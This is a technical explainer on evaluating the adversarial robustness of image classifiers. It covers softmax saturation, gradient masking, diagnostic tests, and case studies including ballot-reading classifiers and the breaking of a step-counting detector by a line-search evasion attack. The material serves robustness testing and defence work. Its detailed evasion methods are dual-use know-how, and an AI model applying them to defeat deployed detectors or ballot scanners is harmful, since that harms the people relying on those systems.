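Yu and Xu explain the improvement by rounding error, which they argue grows as the gap approaches zero and so makes plain cross-entropy fail near the decision boundary. As evidence, they tracked the gap for images on which the rescaled loss fooled the classifier and cross-entropy did not. With cross-entropy, the gap fell quickly to nearly zero and stayed just above it, whereas with the rescaled loss it kept falling and crossed zero.

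Rounding doesn't seem to have been the problem on the TRADES model, since more precise arithmetic didn't fix it. Going from half to double precision makes the relative rounding error of a single operation about four trillion times smaller, but it barely changed the model's accuracy under ordinary PGD.

The result for the hypersphere embedding model supports the same conclusion. All its gaps are below 1, so neither underflow nor absorption can occur in single precision, and the remaining rounding errors are too small to change the sign of many gradient entries. Yet its gain is the largest of the 18 models, at 7.58 points.

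A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes. In the ten-class example that Yu and colleagues used for the four phases of an attack, the true class has a logit of 3.8 before the attack succeeds, the runner-up 3.6 and the next class 2.5. Without rescaling, cross-entropy gives the runner-up 62% of the weight on wrong classes and spreads the rest over classes with much lower logits. Rescaling divides all the logits by the 0.2 gap between the top two, which multiplies them by five and raises the runner-up's share to 99.6%.

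So the rescaled loss spreads its weight more widely than plain cross-entropy does when the gap is large. When the gap is small, it behaves almost like the margin loss and concentrates on the class that is about to overtake the true one. This could also explain why the images stalled just short of the boundary under plain cross-entropy, which still directed part of each step toward other classes.

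Another of Yu and Xu's experiments supports this reading. They used underflow to control how many logits contributed to the gradient on the TRADES model, and the attack grew stronger as more contributed. Including more logits required shrinking all of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the scale. But the arithmetic was in single precision throughout, and the result still depended on the weights.

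Class weighting doesn't explain everything. Schwinn and colleagues studied a model whose logits are all close to zero and whose confidence never exceeds 51%. When they divided the logits by the largest absolute value among them and multiplied by ten, the model's accuracy under a cross-entropy attack fell from 52.34% to 18.29%. Underflow cannot be responsible at such low confidence. The runner-up's share of the weight cannot be the whole reason either, because the margin loss gives the runner-up all the weight and accuracy under it was still 47.78%, compared with 21.33% under the ratio loss.

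In both successful losses, the gradient passes through the divisor. Suppose a change to the image halves all the logits. The gap halves too, so cross-entropy and the margin loss both rise, although the classifier is no closer to changing its answer. A loss that divides by the size of the logits stays the same, so its gradient does not steer the attack toward that change. This explanation is a guess based on one model, and it would not apply to Yu and Xu's loss, which treats its divisor as fixed.

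In the neural level sets result, underflow explains the failure of cross-entropy well, and the margin and rescaled losses reach the same accuracy despite weighting the classes differently. The disagreement is only about the smaller gains on models with ordinary gaps. Testers can use the rescaled loss on those models without accepting the explanation given for it.

### When the logits are the wrong place to attack

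Max-Mahalanobis training replaces the cross-entropy loss used to train the network. The defender fixes a centre $\mu_i$ for each class in the network's feature space and trains the network to map each image $x$ to features $g(x)$ near the centre of its class. The logits are the negative distances from $g(x)$ to the centres, so the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre.

This is the defence on which Tramèr and colleagues found that dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

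This may be because the wrong classes' logits were all close to −200. Dividing them by a constant leaves them nearly tied, so cross-entropy gives each of the nine wrong classes about the same weight. The attack then pulls the features towards nine centres at once, and the pulls partly cancel.

Tramèr and colleagues dropped softmax and the logits altogether. For each wrong class $t$, they ran a separate attack to minimise

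$$\lVert g(x') - \mu_t \rVert_2^2$$

The gradient of this squared distance with respect to the features is proportional to their distance from the target centre. It is therefore large when the classifier is confident in the true class and shrinks only as the features approach the target centre. Attacking with this loss reduced accuracy to under 0.5% at a max-norm limit of 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues left testing the margin loss as an exercise for readers. Croce and Hein's results for the same defence at the same limit show that it also works. Their versions of PGD left about 86% accuracy with cross-entropy and less than 2% with the margin loss. The cross-entropy figure is far above the 24% that Tramèr and colleagues started from, probably because the attacks differed in detail. Choosing one wrong class at a time was therefore nearly enough without going back to the features.

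A second version of the defence added adversarial training. Its accuracy was about 56% when the attack used cross-entropy and 44% when it used the margin loss. AutoAttack lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 43.48%.

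## Telling a stalled attack from a robust model

High robust accuracy can come from a robust model or from a stalled attack, which a better loss can fix. Seven tests help to distinguish the three main causes of a stall from real robustness. The table shows the usual result of each test, though one model can fit more than one column.

| Test | Small gradient with raw steps | Exact zeros | Misleading directions | Real robustness |
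|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient at each step | Tiny gradient, loss creeps up | Zero gradient, input doesn't move | Normal gradient, loss jumps about | Loss rises, then levels off |
| No limit on the change | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high | Often 0% | 0% |
| Larger ε | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls slowly or unevenly | Accuracy falls steadily |
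| More steps and restarts | Slow improvement | Little improvement | Some improvement | Hardly any change |
| Margin loss instead of cross-entropy | Large drop in accuracy | Large drop, if softmax caused the zeros | Unpredictable | A few points either way |
| Gradient-free attack | Often beats PGD | Often beats PGD | Often beats PGD | Does worse than PGD |
| Plot of the loss | Almost flat near the input | Completely flat near the input | Spikes or sudden reversals | Smooth, gentle slope |

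### The tests in order

1. Record the loss and the size of the gradient for each image at every step. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turn such records into automatic alarms. One alarm flags a gradient that is zero or that the code cannot compute. Another flags a run that made at least 1% of its total progress in the last ten steps, because the attack was still improving when it stopped. An attack that creeps forward at a constant rate for 100 steps makes 10% of its progress in the last ten, so this alarm would catch it however small the total. A third flags runs that found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later point that fails. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries.

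2. Remove the limit on the change. Accuracy should then be 0%, as Athalye and colleagues point out, because the attacker can turn any image into an image of another class. The attack should start from the clean image and take enough steps to move a pixel from 0 to 1. Many masked models pass this test. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, identified six CIFAR-10 models with masked gradients, and unlimited PGD reduced five of them to 0%.

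3. Raise ε gradually. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does. It should also fall noticeably. When Gomes doubled the limit from 8/255 to 16/255, nine published defences without signs of masking lost between 26 and 34 points under PGD. Two that did show signs of it, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, lost only 3.5 and 6 points. PGD had left them with 73.5% and 67.5% accuracy at 8/255, but AutoAttack reduced both to 39%.

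4. Give the attack more steps and more random starts. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack had not finished. If accuracy stays the same, that is only weak evidence of robustness. A raw attack that needs 102,000 steps, as on the linear model with a gap of 11.5, will look just as unsuccessful after 1,000 steps as after 100.

5. Replace cross-entropy with the margin loss. A difference of more than a few points is a warning that at least one of the attacks is failing. Similar results don't clear the model, because zeros in the hidden layers or misleading directions can defeat both losses.

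6. Run an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. It can transfer adversarial examples from a substitute model or search using only the target's outputs. An attacker with less information should do worse, so a gradient-free attack that beats PGD suggests masking. Athalye and colleagues add that trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit should not find adversarial examples that PGD missed. A weak gradient-free attack can give false reassurance, though. On one of Gomes's models, an attack that estimates the slope from the outputs at random nearby points left 41% accuracy. PGD left 11.5%, which looks like the healthy order, but AutoAttack left 0%.

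7. Plot the loss around a few inputs. Gomes followed the gradient's direction away from each image and found that in masked networks, the loss rose sharply and then quickly fell again. It helps to plot the margin loss as well, because cross-entropy can look flat around any confidently classified image. A plot covers only one or two directions out of thousands, so a smooth one proves little.

Pintor and colleagues suggest a slightly different order. Before running the full attack, they check a small sample of images for zero gradients and for an unstable loss. To test the loss, they draw 100 points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of each image and raise an alarm if the loss at those points differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average. This calculation divides by the loss at the image, so it fails if rounding has made that loss exactly zero. They leave the unlimited attack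 until last. They also warn that a run without alarms doesn't prove robustness.

### Exact zeros in ballot-reading classifiers

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained the classifiers themselves rather than taking them from real voting machines, and used no defence against adversarial examples. One training set contained only clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles. The other also included borderline marks, which are close to the point at which an optical scanner changes its answer.

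The problem became clear when the attacks could set every pixel to any value. PGD with cross-entropy, with or without momentum, still left 16.6% accuracy on a ResNet-20, a common type of image network, trained with the borderline marks. AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, left 64.4%. The ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy under all three attacks.

To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles and counted the images whose gradient was exactly zero at the first step. Setting these counts beside the results of unlimited AutoPGD shows how closely they are related:

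| Classifier | Training images | Images with zero gradient, out of 1,000 | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small three-layer network | Clear only | 500 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Small three-layer network | With borderline marks | 498 | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Clear only | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | With borderline marks | 179 | 64.4% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the surviving accuracy nearly equals the share of images that had no gradient. In the last row, the figure of 179 images is close to the 16.6% that survived ordinary PGD. AutoPGD did much worse on this model, perhaps because its larger early steps pushed other images into regions where the gradient was also zero.

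Mahmood and colleagues traced the zero gradients to softmax. They worked through the last layer by hand for two similar-looking borderline marks. The mark with logits of 49.2 and −48.6 had a zero gradient, while the one with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a nonzero gradient. They attribute the zeros to 32-bit arithmetic, made worse by a reduced-precision format that graphics processors use to speed up the network's layers.

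The gap for the first mark is 97.8. Single precision underflows at a gap of 87.3 without subnormal numbers and 103.3 with them, so underflow explains the vanished gradient if the hardware or software discarded subnormals, which seems likely. Running the whole network in double precision should then restore the gradient, but Mahmood and colleagues didn't try it.

They repaired the attack by changing the loss. The difference-of-logits ratio doesn't work with only two classes, so they kept just its numerator, the margin loss. The results for AutoPGD on ResNet-20 were:

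| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear only | Margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

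The first row also fails the ε sweep, since accuracy rises as ε increases. The last two rows show that a stalled attack doesn't mean the model is weak. Cross-entropy stalled completely on the model trained with clear bubbles, but that model still withstood the repaired attack at small ε.

The two losses gave almost identical results at every limit on two of the other classifiers, a linear one and a transformer called CaiT. This makes it less likely that the margin loss was a stronger attack in general.

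The single-step attack with cross-entropy reduced the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles to 0% accuracy at 255/255, while the iterative attacks left it at 100%. Athalye and colleagues list this reversal as a sign of gradient masking, because iterative attacks should be stronger. But if the gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 images, the single-step attack should have failed too. The single-step code may have computed its gradient differently.

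These figures are for digital images. After printing and scanning, the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks correctly read 96.2% of the blank bubbles altered by up to 16/255, although the digital versions had fooled it every time. But Mahmood and colleagues calculate that even a 10% success rate could reverse a two-point race if 12% of voters leave that contest blank and every ballot carries the attack.

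### A jagged loss surface

Changing the loss helped an attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere much less. This defence makes copies of an image at several resolutions and adds random noise. It then combines the predictions from several layers of the network using CrossMax, which rescales their scores and takes the third-highest for each class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the defence's loss and found a surface covered in large spikes. Fixing the random noise made the surface much smoother, but it still had a local minimum where an attack could get stuck.

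They also applied a test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack can find one. The original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claimed robustness.

Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. Each row below adds to the one above, starting from PGD, and each figure is an average of ten runs on 100 images at a limit of 8/255:

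| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, a margin-type loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The attack found adversarial examples on the smoother copy, and many of them also fooled the full defence. A separate AutoPGD attack used the same copy and averaging but kept cross-entropy, and it still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 13.8%, so cross-entropy was not the main obstacle.

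The unlimited attack would probably not have revealed this problem. The defence's developers had started from a blank image, allowed unlimited changes and produced recognisable pictures of the target class. Gradients that are useful over long distances can still mislead an attack confined to a small region. AutoAttack also missed most of the vulnerability, although it combines several losses with a gradient-free attack.

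Bugs in attack code can also make a defence look too weak. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, one of the defence's developers found a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Zhang's team now saves the adversarial images and checks them with a separate program. A tester who gets 0% accuracy should do the same before reporting it.

### A model that passed the early tests

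SOAR is a training method that penalises a classifier if small changes to an input could raise its loss. It estimates the effect of those changes from the loss's gradient and curvature. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) explains that both are close to zero when the classifier is correct and very confident, so the penalty disappears whether or not the classifier is robust.

A CIFAR-10 model trained with a penalty computed at the clean image had an average confidence of 99.99%. It kept 89.24% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but adversarial examples transferred from an undefended network reduced its accuracy to 2.86%, so the model was not robust. On average, only 1,043 of the 3,072 entries in its gradient were nonzero, compared with all 3,072 in an adversarially trained model.

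Ma and colleagues link the near-100% confidence to gradient masking, and the zero gradients support that link. But high confidence alone is not enough to diagnose masking. Their ordinary, undefended network had an average confidence of 98.11%, and the same PGD attack still reduced its accuracy to 0.14%.

The revised method computes the penalty after one attack step, at a point where the classifier is usually less sure. The resulting model's average confidence was 97.71%, and 3,069 of its gradient entries were nonzero. Its accuracy was 56.06% after 20 steps of PGD, 54.69% after 1,000 steps, and 79.25% on transferred examples. With ε raised to 1, its accuracy fell to 0%.

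The model had passed most of the tests, but AutoAttack showed that the PGD figure was far too high. All the results below are for a max-norm limit of 8/255:

| Attack | SOAR | Adversarial training, same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | 53.40% | 41.57% |
| AutoPGD with the targeted ratio loss | 18.25% | 38.99% |
| SimBA (gradient-free) | 68.57% | 47.27% |
| Square Attack (gradient-free) | 35.94% | 47.84% |

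Changing the loss lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by less than three points, but it lowered SOAR's by 35. Of the gradient-free attacks, Square Attack did far better than PGD, but SimBA did worse, so a tester who used only SimBA would have seen nothing suspicious.

The unlimited attack was also less informative than it looked. Ma and colleagues kept 20 steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 0.16, and their PGD starts at a random point within ε of the image. With ε set to 1, that random start obscures the image with noise before the attack uses any gradient. The earlier, masked model had 9.7% accuracy in this test, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

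Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to cross-entropy attacks, still partly mask gradients, or use too loose an approximation. They argue that masking can't explain all of its robustness, because gradient-free attacks did not reduce it to 0%. Some of the robustness may well be real, but 18.25% is an upper bound and less than half of what adversarial training achieved with the same architecture.

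### What automated tools can miss

*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a 2026 study of PGD evaluation, notes that robustness results are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues present AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. The ranking helps a tester avoid a poor implementation, but even the highest-ranked attack may fail on a defence unlike those in the benchmark.

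*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a tool that checks for masked gradients before it runs compute-heavy attacks. The check was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models it misses. Part of the check measures whether an attack has reached a point where following the gradient brings no further improvement. In its usual form, this measure shrinks along with the gradient, so an attack that has stalled on a saturated softmax could look finished.

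Zimmermann and colleagues' test can miss a stalled attack in a similar way. It retrains the last layer, which can change the scale of the logits. If very large logit gaps made the original model's gradients vanish, the gradients might return in the modified copy. The attack would then pass the test while still stalling on the original model.

All of these checks are usually summarised as averages, which can hide the most vulnerable inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% robust accuracy does not show how vulnerable the easiest samples to attack are. Its audit looks for failures at the smallest possible changes. An attack that stalls on a few very confident images could miss those failures.

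## A detector that counts gradient steps, and how it was broken

A stalled attack can mislead a detector as well as a tester if the detector runs its own attacks and uses the number of steps they take as evidence. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) built such a detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. (This is Tao Yu's group at Cornell and Ohio State, not the Yu and colleagues who studied rounding errors.) This detector's code led Tramèr and colleagues to the missing sign.

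### The three tests

The detector receives an image that an attacker may already have altered. It applies three tests and rejects the image if it fails any of them:

- The noise test adds random Gaussian noise to the image and sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The image fails if the sum is large. If noise changed the cat photograph's probabilities from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042, the sum would be 1.46, out of a possible 2.
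- The chosen-class test picks another class at random, runs targeted PGD towards it, and counts the steps until the classifier predicts that class. The image fails if the count is high.
- The any-class test runs untargeted PGD away from the predicted class and counts the steps until the prediction changes to anything else. Again, the image fails if the count is high.

An image therefore passes both step tests if it is easy to attack. Yu and colleagues chose this criterion because theoretical work suggests that when inputs have many dimensions, most natural images lie close to a decision boundary. Random noise still seldom changes their classification, because very few directions lead across the boundary within a short distance.

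The developers expected attackers to find it hard to imitate both properties at once. An image that has only just crossed the boundary sits in a small region of the wrong class, and noise tends to move it back into the right one. The attacker can push the image deeper to withstand the noise, but then a new attack should need more steps to move it out again. Tramèr and colleagues mention an earlier defence that relied on noise alone, which other researchers broke with high-confidence adversarial examples, the kind that the step tests should catch.

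An experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs supported this reasoning. The developers ran targeted attacks of up to 400 steps on a standard network, ResNet-101. When the attack ignored the detector, the noise test alone separated altered images from real ones perfectly. When the attack also minimised the noise score, the score fell into the range of real images after about 100 steps. At almost the same point, the chosen-class count began to rise above that of real images. By 400 steps, the middle parts of the count distributions for altered and real images hardly overlapped.

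### Results against the developers' own attack

The developers also designed an adaptive attack on the complete detector, using a loss with four terms. The first makes the classifier predict the wrong class, and the second keeps that prediction stable under noise. The third favours images that nearly reach a random class after a single step towards it. The fourth favours images whose prediction changes after a single step away from the predicted class.

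The attack aims for the clean image's probabilities with those of the true and target classes swapped, rather than 100% confidence in the target class, because the noise test would detect an overconfident image more easily.

On ImageNet, with a max-norm limit of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 20%, the detector caught these shares of the images from the cross-entropy version of the attack:

| Attack's learning rate | Noise test | Chosen-class test | Any-class test | Combined |
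|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |

Every column allows 20% false positives in total, so each test in the combination needs a stricter threshold, and the combination can do worse than one test alone. The lowest detection rate for the combination was 49.0%, or 26.4% when the false positive rate was 10%. The detector did better against attacks that used the margin loss, catching at least 68.8% at the 20% rate. Feature Squeezing, an older detector that compares predictions before and after simple image filters, caught 0.3% or less.

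The developers took the table as evidence of a trade-off, since the attack passes the noise test only by failing the chosen-class test. But the low learning rate seems to leave images too close to the boundary and the high rate to push them too far past it, so a point in between might pass both tests.

The detector was weaker on CIFAR-10, where its worst detection rates were 37.4% and 18.7% at the two false positive rates. The developers advised against using it on such data. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet network, and they argued that images with fewer dimensions lie farther from the decision boundary.

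A NeurIPS reviewer of *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) objected to how the attack approximated the gradients of its third and fourth terms. The paper had treated these terms as non-differentiable, as Tramèr's group later did, but the reviewer pointed out that one can backpropagate through a gradient. The published paper includes that calculation, which took 31 seconds per image instead of 14. The worst detection rate was 53.6%, so the approximation had not been limiting the attack.

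Another reviewer asked what would stop an attacker from treating the detector as a black box and generating images until one passed. The published paper partly answers this with a gradient-free attack on the classifier and detector together, which made little progress against all three tests. The concern was justified, though, because the successful attack also needed only the detector's verdicts once it had a confident adversarial example to start from.

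### Why the count measures confidence

Yu and colleagues use the number of steps to measure distance to the decision boundary. That would be roughly right for signed steps, which all have the same length. But Tramèr and colleagues found that the PGD inside the detector stepped along the raw gradient without taking its sign, and they considered this more serious than the same omission in the attack.

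Raw steps affect the two counts very differently because the two losses use different labels. The chosen-class test uses a class that the classifier does not predict, so its gradient stays large until the test ends. The any-class test uses the predicted class, so when the classifier is confident about an image, the gradient starts near zero and the step count grows exponentially with the logit gap.

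The two-class linear model with 3,072 inputs makes the difference concrete. The developers' settings for ImageNet were a step size of 0.005 and at most 200 steps for the chosen-class test, and a step size of 0.2 and at most 1,000 steps for the any-class test. Both tests had a max-norm limit of 0.03. With those step sizes and no cap on the number of steps, the linear model gives:

| Logit gap | Distance to the boundary (max-norm) | Chosen-class steps | Any-class steps |
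|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0033 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0081 | 10 | 8 |
| 11.5 | 0.0187 | about 20 | about 4,000 |
| 16 | 0.0260 | about 28 | about 360,000 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the distance grows eightfold, the chosen-class count nearly sixfold, and the any-class count about 360,000-fold. In practice, the any-class test would stop at a limit of 1,000 steps, which this model reaches when the gap is about 10.

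The chosen-class count doesn't measure distance alone either, because the length of a raw step also depends on the gradients of the logits. Multiplying the logits by five turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 10 without moving the boundary. The chosen-class count then falls from five steps to one, while the any-class count rises from one to nearly 40.

The developers' running times show the same pattern in real networks. On a real ImageNet photograph, the chosen-class test took 0.40 seconds on average and the any-class test took 4.51 seconds. If the counts measured distance, the any-class test should have finished first, because the nearest wrong class cannot be farther away than a random wrong class, and the any-class test's step size was 40 times as large.

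Images altered by the cross-entropy attack needed only 0.14 seconds in the any-class test. By this measure, they looked far more natural than real images, which fits the detection rates of 0.1% and 0.2% in that column of the table.

The developers had noticed the saturation. They cited it as the reason for using different settings for the any-class test on ImageNet. They also reported that saturated probabilities on clean images made the test ineffective on CIFAR-10, where its detection rate was 0.0% in all twelve of their results.

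A fixed cap on the number of steps would explain such a complete failure. A detector with a 20% false positive rate has to accept 80% of clean images. If more than 20% of clean images reach the cap, the threshold has to be at the cap, and no image can exceed it. Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 classifier had a median gap of 14.4, so with the settings above and the linear model's gradients, more than half of its clean images would reach the cap. The developers adapted the settings to their own CIFAR-10 network, so this calculation shows how the failure could arise, but not how many of their images reached the cap.

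The any-class test was useful on ImageNet, where the developers called it crucial against untargeted attacks. The full detector caught over 99% of images from untargeted cross-entropy attacks, but only 53.8% in the worst case with the margin loss. This may be because an untargeted cross-entropy attack can keep pushing an image towards extreme confidence in a wrong class, which the any-class count measures best.

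### The 8.5% and 32% figures

The two success rates that alerted Tramèr and colleagues match the developers' ImageNet results for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. With a perturbation limit of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught 91.5% of the cross-entropy images and 67.8% of the margin-loss images, so it missed 8.5% and 32.2%.

The figures therefore appear to measure how often altered images got past the detector, not how often PGD fooled the classifier. Two attacks that fool the classifier equally often can still move images different distances past the boundary, and the developers say the margin loss moves them much farther. Images farther past the boundary withstand noise better, so more of the margin loss's images could pass the noise test even if neither attack ever stalled.

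A fading gradient could still contribute, but only late in the attack. These were mainly targeted attacks, so the cross-entropy gradient would have faded after the model already predicted the target class, while the margin loss still provided a gradient.

Other results in the same paper fit this reading. At a limit of 0.03, which leaves less room to go deep, the difference almost disappeared: 1.0% of the cross-entropy images and 1.1% of the margin-loss images got through. When the attacker knew about the detector, the order reversed. In the attacker's best case at a 20% false positive rate, 51% of cross-entropy images escaped detection, compared with 31% of margin-loss images.

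The two papers also disagree about how the attack turned gradients into steps. Yu and colleagues state that all their attacks used Adam, which largely cancels the effect of the gradient's size, so leaving out the sign function would have made little difference to the reported figures. But Tramèr and colleagues found that the attack code used the raw gradient for its steps.

The developers' other results are easier to explain if their adaptive attack used Adam. With 50 raw gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients of length 1, the attack could have moved an ImageNet picture of the usual size by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance, or about 0.001 per pixel value. Yet they report that it fooled the classifier almost every time and often left visible distortion.

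One possible explanation is that the released code contained a raw PGD routine, which the detector used to count steps, while the reported attacks ran through Adam. But Tramèr's group says explicitly that the attack and the detector both lacked the sign. The developers replied that they had intended PGD to have no sign, which doesn't settle which routine produced the figures. (Their paper does define PGD, as cross-entropy with clipping to the permitted range, and notes that other authors use the name for the signed method. The definition leaves open whether the gradient is normalised.)

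So the 8.5% and 32% figures are poor evidence that raw steps stalled the attack. Pintor and colleagues provide better evidence. They attacked one of the detector's components, apparently the noise test, on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of about 0.031. After 50 raw steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 77%, and 74% of the runs were still improving when they stopped. Even without a perturbation limit, the attack failed on eight of ten images.

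With normalised steps and 100 iterations, robust accuracy fell to 1%. This experiment changed both the step rule and the number of steps, but the size of the drop and the very small gradients that Pintor's group observed suggest that the step rule caused most of the drop. AutoPGD, which also normalises its steps, reduced accuracy to 3% with cross-entropy. With the difference-of-logits ratio, the usual remedy for saturation, it reduced accuracy only to 68%, because the attack could not avoid rejection by the detector.

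### Searching the line between two images

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could minimise the developers' four-term loss. Only the misclassification term had an adjustable weight, and they suspected that this term would dominate the others. If so, the trade-off in the developers' results could be partly due to poor optimisation.

Vanishing gradients may have made this worse. The fourth term, meant to defeat the any-class test, raises the loss for the predicted class after one raw step. When the classifier is confident about an image, the step barely changes it and the gradient of this loss is close to zero, so the term would contribute almost nothing.

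Their own attack dealt with the goals one after the other. (They could also have matched the internal features of a natural image, as they did against a similar detector.) They first ran 100 steps of signed PGD from the original image $x$ to get a confident adversarial example $x'$, ignoring the detector. Then they looked for a suitable point on the straight line between the two images:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1 - \alpha)\,x$$

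Here α is a position on the line, not a step size. At α = 0 the point is the original image, and at α = 1 it is the confident adversarial example. Every point between them is within the perturbation limit if $x'$ is, so the search cannot violate the threat model.

A first version tried 1,000 values of α for each image, spaced about 0.001 apart. This took several minutes per image because the detector runs its own PGD for every check. It also missed some solutions, since the required α was sometimes below 0.0001. A binary search halves the remaining interval with each check, so 14 checks narrow it to less than 0.0001.

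However, the paper's update rules don't match its formula for the line. If a point passes the noise test but needs too many steps, it is too far past the boundary and should move back towards the original, which means a smaller α. The printed rule instead raises the lower end of the interval, which makes α larger. The rule for a point that fails the noise test is also reversed. Both rules would be correct if α were measured from the adversarial example instead of the original, so this is probably a notation error.

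The search also needs a check on the label. The original image will usually pass the detector's tests, and so will many points close to it, but the classifier still gets them right. A search that stopped at the first point to pass could return a harmless image. A rule consistent with the formula is:

| Prediction at the midpoint | Noise test | Step tests | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Either | Either | Raise the lower end to the midpoint |
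| Wrong | Fail | Pass | Raise the lower end to the midpoint |
| Wrong | Pass | Fail | Reduce the upper end to the midpoint |
| Wrong | Pass | Pass | Stop: the attack has succeeded |
| Wrong | Fail | Fail | Make a new $x'$ and start again |

The search assumes that the classifier's confidence in the wrong class rises steadily from the boundary to $x'$. If the confidence rises and falls instead, the search might discard the half of the interval that contains a solution. The attacker can then choose a new $x'$ and search along a different line.

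The linear model helps explain why a point that passes both tests should exist. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input, the amount the developers used on ImageNet, typically changes the logit gap by only about 1.1, because most of the random changes cancel. Changing each input by 0.03 in the worst direction changes the gap by 18.4. Noise is therefore very unlikely to flip an image with a gap of 5, but an attack can flip it easily.

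In the linear model, a genuine dog and a disguised cat that the model calls a dog get the same results on all three tests if both have a gap of 5. The conflict that the developers relied on arises only if adversarial examples sit in narrow pockets with boundaries on many sides, and the linear model has no such pockets. Real networks may have some, but for the conflict to arise, they would have to be narrow along almost every line an attacker might try.

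Raw steps also make the detector easier to evade. The any-class threshold must be high enough to accept very confident natural images, so a moderately confident adversarial example passes that test without being especially close to the boundary.

The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and to under 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. The developers had reported catching 84.0% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 0.03. They compared this with the 45.8% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, an accuracy figure that largely held up.

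### Whether signed steps would have made it stronger

Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have been more effective if it had counted signed steps, but they left this for readers to test. In their retest, Pintor and colleagues normalised the attack's steps, not those of the detector's counter, so they did not answer the question.

Signed steps should at least repair the any-class test. With steps of 0.005, the linear model at a gap of 16 needs six signed steps instead of about 360,000 raw ones, so saturated clean images would no longer force the threshold up to the cap. The steps would have to be smaller, though, because six steps of 0.005 already reach the limit of 0.03, which leaves very few different counts for telling images apart. With steps of 0.0005, a gap of 2 needs seven steps and a gap of 16 needs 53.

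A better count would not make the tests conflict again. A disguised cat that is as far from the boundary as a typical dog would also have a typical signed count, and the attacker could still use the line search to look for one. But a better count might change how many images the attacker can disguise within the limit. On the linear model, a cat with a gap of 11.5 can become a dog with a gap of up to 6.9, which is large enough to withstand the ImageNet noise. A cat with a gap of 16 can only become a dog with a gap of up to 2.4, and noise would noticeably change its probabilities. If clean images typically had gaps much larger than 2.4, the noise test could catch this second disguised cat, and the attacker would need a larger perturbation to evade the test.

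## Judging other detectors that read confidence, loss or gradient size

When PGD runs for its full number of steps, the classifier usually assigns abnormally high confidence to the wrong class, because the attack keeps raising the loss after the image is misclassified. Attacks that look for the smallest change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stop just past the decision boundary, where the classifier's confidence is abnormally low. Detectors can easily flag both kinds of image, but an attacker doesn't have to produce either.

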